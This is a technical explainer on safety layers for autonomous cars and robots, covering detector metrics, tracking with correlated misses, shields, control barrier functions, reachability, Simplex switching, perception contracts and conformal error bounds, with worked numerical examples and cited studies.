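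Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a threshold, often 0.7 for cars. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes. *GTR* (2026) reports an mAP of up to 59.4 out of 100 for a real-time detector on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. *RF-DETR* (2025) warns that designers now tailor detectors and their training to COCO.

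IoU does not distinguish between placing an object too near and placing it too far away. If the detector places the 5 m long van 0.8 m off in either direction, the IoU is 4.2/5.8, or 0.72, and the detection counts as correct. Placing the van too near makes the car brake early, but placing it too far away can leave the car 0.3 m inside the van if the error persists and the error bound is 0.5 m.

mAP also gives a parked car behind a fence the same weight as the van ahead, and it is the same whether the detector takes 10 ms or 200 ms. Nor does it depend on whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that in fast-changing surroundings, losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same time.

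Several newer metrics are designed to measure what matters for driving. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) ignores hidden objects and compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, while *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for detection time. Liao and colleagues use NDS-USC. Half of this score is the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The other half rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. In the team's earlier driving simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for NDS-USC.

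But that was a test of the team's own metric, and mAP did better in an independent comparison. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in a simulated car whose planner had learned by imitation. mAP correlated at 0.90 with the number of collisions, and a version that gave nearby objects more weight reached 0.96. A "planner-centric" metric, which measures how far detection errors shift the planned path, reached only 0.77.

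That last result seems to conflict with *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020), in which people sided with the planner-centric metric 79% of the time when it disagreed with standard ones. The conflict may arise because the planner makes errors of its own, a weakness that *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out.

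mAP is a reasonable metric for choosing between detectors, and weighting it by distance improves it. But a safety layer needs the detector's worst error and longest miss, which can't be determined from correlations between averages.

Safety weighting can also be used in training. Liao and colleagues weight each part of an object by (distance to its centre / distance to that part)^α. With α = 4, the van's rear end, 21 m away, gets a weight of 1.57, and its front end, 26 m away, gets 0.67. They added this weighting to the training of SparseDrive, a system that learned to drive by imitating recorded human driving. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The nuScenes Detection Score, the usual measure, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing by that score would have favoured the version with more collisions.

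### Setting the confidence threshold

The detector passes on only boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed, of 1,000 | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 0.5 |

The safety rule cannot account for a pedestrian the detector misses, but false alarms also cause harm because they make the car brake needlessly. If this happens once a minute, the driver behind will eventually hit the car, unless its owner switches the system off first. A low detection threshold makes sense for a slow robot arm, where a needless stop loses only a few seconds of work, but a needless stop on a motorway is much more dangerous.

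Designers can set a low score threshold and then wait for later frames to confirm each detection. Schreier and colleagues kept boxes with a score of at least 0.3, removed duplicates, and passed an object to the planner only after detecting it in four consecutive frames. At 20 lidar scans a second, the fourth detection comes 0.15 s after the first. A car at 15 m/s travels 2.25 m in that time, so the safety rule has to account for the delay.

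### Tracking and correlated errors

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and may also keep a probability that each object exists. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much this probability depends on assumptions about missed detections.

In their example, the tracker is 99.9% sure of a car, and then the detector misses it three times in a row. If each miss has an independent chance of 5%, three in a row have a chance of 0.05³, or 0.000125. The probability that the car exists drops to

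0.000125 × 0.999 / (0.000125 × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11,

so the tracker nearly gives up on a real car. But the car was distant and probably dark, and whatever hid it in one frame also hid it in the next. When Motro and Ghosh allow for misses that persist, the probability is 0.875.

The same mistake of treating misses in successive frames as independent makes test results look far too good. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if one stopped car in a thousand has a shape or colour that the detector never recognises, the probability is at least one in a thousand. *The missing link* (2021) therefore requires an explicit argument that links errors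 in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors.

Thirty frames of one pedestrian show the same coat against the same hedge in the same light, so they are not 30 independent tests. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two frames. For n = 30 and ρ = 0.9, this gives 1.1. A team that wants to establish a low miss rate should count pedestrians and recordings, not frames. Some newer methods build this in, such as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), whose bound on failed detections allows for correlation over time.

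### Preparing a detector for use

The team starts with the safety rules. For each rule, it lists the objects the rule depends on, including unusual forms such as a person crouching or carrying a ladder, and works out how far away the detector must find them. At 15 m/s, the car in the earlier example needed 21.3 m to stop, including its error margin. A latency of 0.2 s adds 3 m, so the car must detect a stationary person at 25 m or more.

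Next, the team collects and labels data from the whole operational design domain, including night, rain and low sun if the car will drive in them. It should assign whole recordings to either training or testing. If frames from one drive end up in both, the detector will be tested on scenes it was trained on.

The team should break down the results by distance, occlusion, light and weather. Piazzoni and colleagues also divide the space around the car into zones according to which sensors cover them. A low overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. For example, if half-hidden pedestrians at night make up 2% of the test, a detector that misses 20% of them and 0.6% of everything else has an overall miss rate of about 1%. The team should also record whether each position error was towards the car or away from it, because it will need these errors to set ε.

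Finally, the team freezes the network's parameters, the image size, the confidence threshold, the duplicate removal, any text prompts and the tracker's settings, since changing any of them can change what the detector misses. Converting the detector to run on a different computer can also change this. Some of the software that runs YOLO26 does not support its default output, so the export tool automatically switches to the older output, which needs duplicate removal. The team therefore has to test the exported detector on the computer that will run it.

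## Choosing how unsafe actions are corrected

Even if the detector lists every object at its true position, so that the error bound ε is zero, the task policy can propose an action that breaks the rule, and the safety layer must correct it. The safety layer can replace the action with one from a list of allowed actions, change it just enough to satisfy the rule, start a prepared emergency manoeuvre, or switch to another controller. The choice affects how smoothly the machine moves, how often the safety layer intervenes, and how much designers must know about the machine in advance.

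### Shields

A classic shield works on a simplified model with finitely many states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

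Software turns this description into a game with 602 states, in which the environment controls the flows and the shield controls the valve. It discards the states that break the rule, then every state from which the environment could cause a violation whatever the valve does, and repeats this until none are left to discard. In each remaining state, at least one valve position is guaranteed to lead to another remaining state, so the shield always has an allowed action. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which would fill the tank from 94.

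A shield can act before the policy, giving it a list of allowed actions, or after it, replacing forbidden ones. The shield's position also affects what the policy learns during training. In the basic version of replacement, the shield picks an arbitrary allowed action, which may be a poor one for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy rank actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked allowed one.

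They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some behaviour permitted by the model could then lead to a violation. This makes the shield as permissive as its model allows, but a crude model permits many behaviours that never occur, so the shield can forbid actions that are safe in practice. The model may also be wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that most shields assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true. Their shield uses a set of possible transition probabilities and keeps the chance of obeying the rule above a threshold even in the worst case within that set.

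A finite list of actions is awkward for a robot that steers and accelerates by continuous amounts. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) defines the rules over real numbers, so that its shield can return the allowed action closest to the proposed one.

Such checks can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task. None of the best five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. In a further test, the five had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%, which a shield cut to zero. The shield overrode only 5% to 11% of actions but had to check all of them, which led to a 31- to 40-fold time overhead.

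Corsi and colleagues reduce this overhead by proving in advance that the policy is safe in some regions of its input space and calling the shield only outside those regions. But each proof applies to only one network, so a team has to repeat the proofs whenever it retrains the policy.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h, such as the one Bahati and colleagues compute from an occupancy map, is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that an action must meet. In its simplest form it is

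ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action and α is a positive constant, the decay rate. Far from danger h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all.

For a robot arm, h can be the distance between the tool and an obstacle. If the tool approaches at speed u, then ḣ = −u. When the tool is 0.10 m away and the decay rate is 2 per second, the condition becomes −u ≥ −2 × 0.10, so the tool may approach at no more than 0.20 m/s. If the task policy proposes 0.50 m/s, the safety layer reduces it to 0.20 m/s. The limit falls to 0.10 m/s at 0.05 m and 0.02 m/s at 0.01 m, so the tool slows down as it gets closer and never touches the obstacle.

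A real controller holds each command for a short interval T. At the highest allowed speed, the tool covers a fraction αT of the remaining distance to the obstacle in each interval. With T = 0.1 s and α = 2, this fraction is one fifth, but with α above 10 the tool could hit the obstacle before the next check. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α to be less than 1/T.

When an action has several components, the safety layer finds the nearest allowed action by solving

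minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u_task is the proposed action and x is the state. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to be minimised contains squares while the constraint, for most machines, is linear in u. A computer can solve it within a control cycle. If the tool is moving towards a flat wall at 0.50 m/s and along it at 0.30 m/s, the program cuts the first figure to 0.20 and leaves the second alone. The tool can therefore carry on with much of its task.

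Cars are harder because the policy controls acceleration, but the gap's rate of change at any moment depends only on the speed, so the condition on the gap d contains no action to correct. One standard fix, the high-order barrier function, applies the condition twice. It defines h₁ = ḋ + γd and requires ḣ₁ ≥ −γh₁. For the van 21 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, h₁ is −15 + 21 = 6, which counts as safe. But the second condition requires braking at 9 m/s², and the car can brake at only 6 m/s². The program has no solution, even though the car could still stop in 18.75 m.

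A better choice is h = d − v²/(2B), the gap minus the stopping distance at full braking B. Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition. In the same situation h is 2.25 m, and a decay rate of 2 per second requires the car to slow at 4.2 m/s² or more, whereas the braking rule with no error bound would still allow it to accelerate at 2 m/s². The barrier function stops the car from holding its speed at a gap of 26.25 m, compared with 20.25 m for the braking rule. Intervening earlier allows gentler braking, but it also slows the car in some situations where the braking rule would not intervene.

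Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that safety depends heavily on the choice of function. They simulated a small car on a race track, driven by a planner that samples possible trajectories. With a high-order barrier function that ignored the limits on acceleration and steering, only 68 of 100 runs ended without a collision. With a function built by a more elaborate method called backstepping, 86 did. Both are called "control barrier functions", but the safety theorem applies only when every state in the safe set has an allowed action.

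When the function is valid, the condition also helps after small disturbances. Ames and colleagues point out that if something pushes the machine just outside the safe set, h is negative and the condition requires h to increase. Other versions of the condition add a margin for measurement error.

### Computing the largest safe set

Engineers often design a barrier function by hand, and it may cover only part of the true safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set, using the equation that Nakamura and colleagues applied to the bag of sweets. Here the machine's physical state x replaces the learned internal state, and ℓ is usually the distance to the nearest failure. The solution V(x) is the smallest distance to failure that the machine will ever reach if it always acts as safely as possible. The largest safe set contains every state where V is at least zero, and the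 best fallback is the action that leads to the highest V.

The usual method stores V at every point of a grid and updates it until the values settle. Wang and colleagues describe their car's state with five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 20 values would raise this to 3.2 billion, and a seventh of the same size would raise it to 64 billion. Special hardware helps a little. One system that Wang and colleagues describe re-solves a four-variable problem four times a second as obstacles move.

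Neural networks can approximate V for larger problems, and reinforcement learning can train them using only a simulator. In the race-track test, Wang and colleagues' networks for V kept at least 99% of runs free of collisions on average. Such networks come with no proof of safety, so their designers have to test them after training. For a more detailed race car, Wang and colleagues simulated two seconds of driving from each of a million starting states. The test they chose allowed failures from up to 1% of the states classed as safe, which would be far too many for a car on a public road.

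A larger safe set did not make the small car faster. With the exact safe set, the car passed an average of 80 markers per collision-free run. With a learned barrier function that wrongly rejected many safe states, it passed 90, also without collisions. Designers may therefore gain little from computing the largest safe set if the policy rarely needs the extra states.

### Predictive filters and backup manoeuvres

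A predictive filter does not need the safe set in advance. In each cycle it simulates the proposed action for one interval, followed by the fallback. If the simulated machine hits nothing and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it checked in the previous cycle. The van's braking rule is a case of this method simple enough to solve with a formula.

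Simulation also works with bends, several obstacles and fallbacks that include steering. If the model has bounded errors, the filter has to simulate the whole set of positions the machine might reach. A more flexible version searches for a complete plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and whose last state is safe. This can give smoother corrections, but the search takes time.

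The filter intervenes less often when it has a better fallback. If a car's only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the filter must slow the car for an obstacle that it could easily steer around. Adding a steering manoeuvre to the fallback lets the filter accept more actions without weakening the safety proof.

Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter can work even where the map is incomplete. A robot among stationary obstacles can treat unobserved space as occupied, and accept an action only if it can then stop inside the free space it has observed. New observations can only enlarge that free space, so a stop that was possible before remains possible. The argument fails if something moves into the free space.

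A backup barrier function combines this method with the previous one. It takes h to be the smallest clearance along the simulated fallback, then limits how fast h may fall. This respects the limits of the brakes and steering, but can require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues replaced the many constraints with one smooth approximation, and only 73 of 100 runs ended without a collision. They suspect the approximation caused the failures.

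### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers and a decision module that switches between them. One controller performs well but nobody can verify it, and the other is simple and trusted. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

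The trusted controller can keep the machine safe only if it takes over in certain states, which make up its recoverable region. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a rover's trusted controller brakes as hard as it can, so the region contains the states from which the rover can still stop in time.

The module has to switch before the machine leaves this region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the region by the largest possible change in the state over one cycle. For the car at 15 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s uses up 1.51 m of the gap and adds 0.50 m to the stopping distance. If 2 m/s² is the car's maximum acceleration, the module should switch when the gap exceeds the stopping distance by less than 2.01 m.

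A trusted controller can do more than make an emergency stop. For example, it might keep a car in its lane at low speed until the module returns control to the learned policy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return once the system is safe and stable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the switch must leave enough time for delays in sensing and handover.

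### The condition they share

All four mechanisms fit one description by Hsu and colleagues. A safety filter has a monitor, a fallback and an intervention scheme. The monitor gives each state and proposed action a number, Δ(x, u). The system is safe for every possible task policy if three statements hold:

- If Δ(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not a failure and, after action u, the fallback can keep the machine safe forever.
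- Whenever the fallback's own action passes the monitor, the action chosen by the intervention scheme passes too, whatever the policy proposed.
- The fallback's action passes the monitor at the start.

The first statement must hold for every disturbance possible under the model. For a barrier function, the monitor is the inequality, the intervention scheme is the quadratic program, and the fallback is the action that raises h fastest, without which the program would have no solution.

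Borquez and Fisac also state an assumption that the theorem leaves implicit, namely that the fallback must pass the monitor again after any accepted action. An overly strict monitor can violate this assumption by accepting an action and, one cycle later, rejecting a fallback that would have worked. The second statement no longer applies in that state, so the intervention scheme could allow any action.

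### When the correction itself fails

The most obvious failure is that no action is allowed. The high-order barrier function above failed this way by requiring braking at 9 m/s², and Kim and colleagues describe the problem as common to most shields. Before deployment, their software checks whether at least one action satisfies all the rules for every possible observation. If not, designers have to change the rules or the machine.

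The check was applied to a robot that had learned to navigate without a map by reinforcement learning. Without a shield, the robot reached its goal in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. If the shield's rules pass the check, it always has a safe action to substitute for an unsafe one, provided the model of the robot's motion is correct.

A predictive filter can also fail to find a new plan in time. In that case, Hsu and colleagues suggest continuing with the last plan that worked, since it ends in a safe state. The software must then keep that plan ready and promptly detect that the search has failed.

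Rules can conflict on a robot arm, as they do in traffic. Suppose a tool is 0.05 m from a shelf on its right, while a person's hand, 0.05 m to its left, approaches at 0.30 m/s. With the same decay rate of 2 per second, the rule for the shelf limits the tool to 0.10 m/s to the right, but the rule for the hand requires at least 0.20 m/s in that direction, so no speed satisfies both.

When safety conflicts with the task, a controller can sacrifice the task. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes controllers that pursue the control objective subject to the safety condition. This doesn't resolve a conflict between two safety rules, such as avoiding a shelf and avoiding a person's hand. Designers can compute one safe set for both rules together, so that the tool never enters a narrow space by the shelf while a hand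 is near. If they can't, they have to decide in advance which rule to break, and touching the shelf is clearly better than hitting the hand.

A machine can also follow every safety rule and make no progress. If the safety layer assumes that pedestrians may do anything physically possible, it may block every path for a robot in a crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Narrower assumptions, based on traffic rules or on how people have just behaved, let the robot move again, but the safety guarantee then holds only if people keep behaving that way.

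Quadratic programs can make a machine freeze even among stationary objects. Suppose a tool's goal lies behind a wide flat panel. The program removes the motion into the panel and keeps the motion along it, so the tool slides to the point opposite its goal and stays there. If someone nudges it sideways, it slides back. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about resting points like this one.

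The safety layer cannot get the robot round the panel by choosing the nearest allowed action, so the task policy or a planner has to supply a route. Kim and colleagues instead use a shield that can forbid the robot to return to the same region within a set number of steps, to keep it from going in circles.

Chatter occurs when a policy keeps choosing actions that lead towards the boundary of the safe set and a switching filter keeps overriding them. Near the van, the car might repeatedly accelerate at 2 m/s² in one cycle and brake at 6 m/s² soon after. Reachability makes this worse, because its best fallback usually uses the brakes or steering at full strength. A barrier function reduces chatter by limiting the action earlier. In a Simplex system, designers can set a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away. The module might start braking when the spare distance falls below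 2 m and return control only above 5 m.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) makes the handover between the two controllers smoother by mixing their outputs with weights that change gradually. The mixture needs its own safety check because if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average of the two can steer straight into it.

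### How cautious to make the filter

Borquez and Fisac also used the racing simulation described earlier to test how the decay rate affects speed and safety. They trained the task policy by reinforcement learning on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The test tracks had corners of up to 135° and some right turns, which the policy had not been trained on.

The filter was a backup barrier function with three fallbacks: braking while steering straight ahead, fully left or fully right. It allowed the clearance along the best fallback to shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. The cautious filter used γ = 0.08 and the permissive one 0.55.

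A third version adjusted γ between these values according to the policy's confidence. A network trained to compress and reconstruct the policy's sensor data supplied the estimate. Large reconstruction errors meant that the surroundings looked unfamiliar, so the filter became more cautious. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps with each version on each surface:

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Mean lap time, normal grip (s) | Crashes, slippery track | Mean lap time, slippery track (s) |
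|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | no completed laps |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Confidence-adjusted | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

With normal grip, the confidence-adjusted filter and the two fixed filters all eliminated crashes. Filtered laps took about 7 s longer than the 15 laps the policy completed without a filter. On the slippery track, two laps with the permissive filter also ran out of time. With the confidence-adjusted filter, the policy completed every lap on both surfaces, and its laps were faster than with the cautious filter, by 1.2 s with normal grip and 0.5 s on the slippery track.

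This is encouraging, but the confidence estimate did not measure grip. It fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and poor grip happened to matter most there. On an icy corner with a familiar shape, confidence could remain high and the filter would stay permissive.

The experiment is also small. A filter with a true crash rate of 5% per lap would still complete 60 independent laps without a crash about one time in twenty. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary and want tests on real robots. Until then, a fixed cautious setting is the safer choice where the road surface is uncertain, since it had the same crash record and added little time.

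### Matching the mechanism to the machine

A barrier function suits a robot arm that accepts speed commands, because the distance to an obstacle then responds directly to the action. For a car, a predictive filter with a braking fallback avoids the search for a valid barrier function. Shields suit problems with a modest number of distinct states, or rules about the order of events. Simplex is attractive when a team already has a trusted controller. All of them need an accurate model of how the machine moves:

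| Mechanism | What designers must supply | What it guarantees if the model is right | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A rule and a simplified model, usually with finitely many states | The machine obeys the rule and always has an allowed action | The model grows quickly with detail, and checking every action can be slow |
| Barrier function with quadratic program | A function that leaves an allowed action everywhere in the safe set | The machine stays in the safe set | Valid functions are hard to find, and the machine may get stuck |
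| Predictive or backup filter | A fallback and a set of safe end states | The fallback always remains available | Each cycle needs a simulation or search, and a weak fallback causes many interventions |
| Simplex | A trusted controller, its recoverable region and rules for switching both ways | The machine stays in the recoverable region | Handovers can be abrupt, and the trusted controller usually performs worse |
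| Reachability, used to compute the safe set for a filter | A motion model with no more than about six variables | The safe set is the largest possible, apart from grid error | Memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables |

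## Allowing for the detector's errors

The correction methods above treat an obstacle's position as known. Detectors make at least five kinds of error, and a wider margin in the safety rule deals with only one of them and part of another. The examples below use the car travelling at 15 m/s:

| Kind of error | Example | Does a wider margin help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | The detector places the van 0.5 m too far away | Yes, if the margin is at least as large as the error |
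| Late report | The list shows the van's position 0.2 s ago | Yes, if the delay has a known limit (here the car covers 3 m) |
| Wrong class | The detector labels a pedestrian as a post, so the rule assumes no movement | Only by luck |
| Miss | The van is not on the list | No |
| Invented object | The list contains a van that does not exist | No, the car brakes for it even earlier |

If the detector lists an object three seconds late, the object counts as missed for those three seconds, so a margin for delay covers only short, bounded delays.

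In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it had changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored that person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these lapses did not necessarily cause the crashes.

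Designers can prevent a classification error from making the system ignore a pedestrian by not using an object's class to decide whether it is an obstacle. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), collision avoidance needs only the obstacle's distance, within a bounded error, and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. The class still helps predict how the object will move. If the class switches between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the safety layer can assume the faster of the two.

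### Subtracting an error bound

A barrier function can allow for position error by subtracting ε from the measured gap, as the braking rule does. With a decay rate of 2 per second, the earlier robot arm could move its tool toward a flat wall 0.10 m away at up to 0.20 m/s. If the measurement may be wrong by up to 3 cm, the true gap could be only 0.07 m, and the limit falls to 0.14 m/s. The tool now stops at a measured gap of 3 cm, where the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 6 cm, so it may stop too far away to pick a part off a shelf.

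Subtraction is enough here because the direction of a flat wall is the same from everywhere. Near a round post, an error in position also changes the direction in which the post lies, so a movement meant to pass beside it may head partly towards it. The faster the movement, the more this matters. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, account for both effects with the condition

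ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂),

where x̂ is the estimated state and u the action. L₁ is the most that the terms independent of the action can change per unit of error, and L₂ is the same for the action's effect on h.

For the flat wall, L₁ is 2 and L₂ is zero, which gives 0.14 m/s again. For a post with a radius of 0.10 m, L₂ is 10 per metre, and the condition becomes

approach speed + 0.3 × total speed ≤ 0.14 m/s.

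A tool heading straight for the post may move at 0.11 m/s, and one passing sideways at 0.47 m/s. The first limit is stricter than necessary, because an error in direction could only make a head-on path less direct. With an error bound of 0.10 m, equal to the post's radius, backing away does not help satisfy the condition, so no action satisfies it at measured gaps below 10 cm.

Dean and colleagues also use the condition in reverse, to work out how much error the machine can tolerate in each state. The team can then collect more training images where the tolerance is small.

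They tested the filter on a simulated Segway with a hand-written balancing controller and a camera-based estimator trained on 800 labelled images. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the robust version (ε = 0.2). The estimation error in the robust run reached 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run.

The theorem also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. A pedestrian behind a lorry breaks this assumption, because the camera image is the same whether or not anyone is there.

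### When the error is large

Dean and colleagues evaluate the safety condition at one estimated state and subtract a correction. Other filters look for an action that is safe in every state the machine might be in. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that filters using a single estimate tend to allow more collisions as the error grows. Filters that cover every possible state tend to make the machine hesitate. If the obstacle may be slightly to the left or right, neither swerve is safe in both cases.

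The compromise uses the worst case for the terms that don't depend on the action, and the single estimate for the action's effect. A short calculation can then certify many of the chosen actions as safe for the whole set of possible states. In a second version, a neural network learns to imitate the worst-case correction, then to reduce it wherever simulated runs had more safety margin than they needed. The learned version is faster and less cautious, but has no formal guarantee.

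Rober and colleagues simulated 1,000 quadrotor flights past an obstacle for each filter, using a hand-designed controller that headed for the goal. At an error setting of 0.30, 17.7% of flights with a standard barrier function were unsafe, compared with none for either new version. A filter covering every possible state also had no unsafe flights, but 2% of its flights ran out of time. It took 45 ms per decision, compared with 0.57 ms for the learned version. Rober and colleagues did not test Dean and colleagues' filter, which they describe as difficult or impossible to construct for some large errors.

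On a four-legged robot walking between two obstacles, the standard filter avoided collisions in seven of ten runs and the learned filter in all ten. The robot had no detector. It was given the obstacles' starting positions, but its estimate of how far it had walked was up to 18% too low, and the team added a 15 cm sideways error. These errors affect the gap much as a detector error would, although drift builds up gradually and a detector's error can jump between frames.

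### Perception contracts

A single error bound has to cover the worst conditions, so it is needlessly large in good ones. A perception contract instead specifies, for each true state, the set of outputs the detector might produce. It must meet two requirements:

- The detector's real output always lies in that set, which researchers call conformance.
- Whichever output in the set the controller receives, its action keeps the machine in the safe set.

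The machine cannot look up the contract directly, because it doesn't know the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore work backwards from each output to all the states that could have produced it, and give the controller the riskiest one. Suppose that in fog a detector reports between 0.9 and 1.2 times the true distance. A reading of 24 m could then come from a vehicle between 20 and 26.7 m away, so the car acts as if the vehicle were 20 m away.

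Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control with lane keeping. The perception system combined a YOLO detector, a lane-finding network and a depth camera. All the controllers were hand-written, and braking used the formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the real perception system, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. With the correction, it was safe in 33 of those 45 (73%). The corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

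Miao and colleagues learned the contract from 5,000 pairs of true states and detector outputs. It held for 91.2% of the test data. In all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, they found true states outside the set that the contract allowed. Nine of the 12 used the same steering controller and none used the simplest one, so the choice of controller seems to matter too. The safety theorem assumes a contract that always holds, and Miao and colleagues expect that no method that learns contracts from data will produce one.

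Contracts are also an awkward way to handle missed detections. In one of the foggy scenes, YOLO did not detect the vehicle ahead. If a contract included "no vehicle" among the possible outputs for that state, every report of an empty road would be compatible with a vehicle directly ahead, and the car could never set off.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to set a bound that the next error will fall within with a stated probability. For example, a team compares the detector's output with the true position in 999 calibration cases, sorts the errors by size and takes the 990th smallest as the bound. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 errors, so it has at least a 99% chance of being within the bound.

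This works for any detector, whatever the shape of the errors' distribution. However, the 99% is an average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 999, the true figure usually lies between about 98.3% and 99.5%.

The failure rate of a bound on the detector's error is a probability per case. At ten decisions a second, a 1% failure rate means one breach every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. Most will be harmless, because there is room to spare or because the detector placed the object nearer than it was. But breaches tend to come in runs. At the same average rate, the bound could fail for three seconds straight every five minutes, and a car at 15 m/s travels 45 m in that time.

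A team can get a more useful figure by calibrating on whole drives. It takes the largest error from each of 999 drives and uses the 990th smallest as the bound. This bound has a 99% chance of holding throughout the next drive, but it is wider and requires far more data.

Misses also limit the method. A missed object has no measured position, so its error should be counted as infinite. If the detector missed ten of the 999 objects, the 990th smallest error is infinite, and no finite margin gives 99% coverage. Leaving the missed objects out of the calibration produces a finite bound, but it applies only to objects the detector finds.

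The main assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) gives the precise condition that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new one must not change their joint distribution. Successive states of a moving machine do not satisfy this, and a drive in snow does not resemble a calibration set from summer. Learned perception is also susceptible to deliberate attacks, as Rober and colleagues note, and these can cause errors far outside the calibrated range.

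### Adapting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the bound as errors come in. Each step uses a working failure rate α_t, which changes according to

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With a target of 20% and λ = 0.05, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. A lower working rate means a wider bound, so a run of failures quickly makes the machine more cautious.

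The long-run share of failures approaches the target however conditions change. With these settings and a working rate that starts at the target, the share over 1,000 steps will be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because the failures can still cluster at the worst moment.

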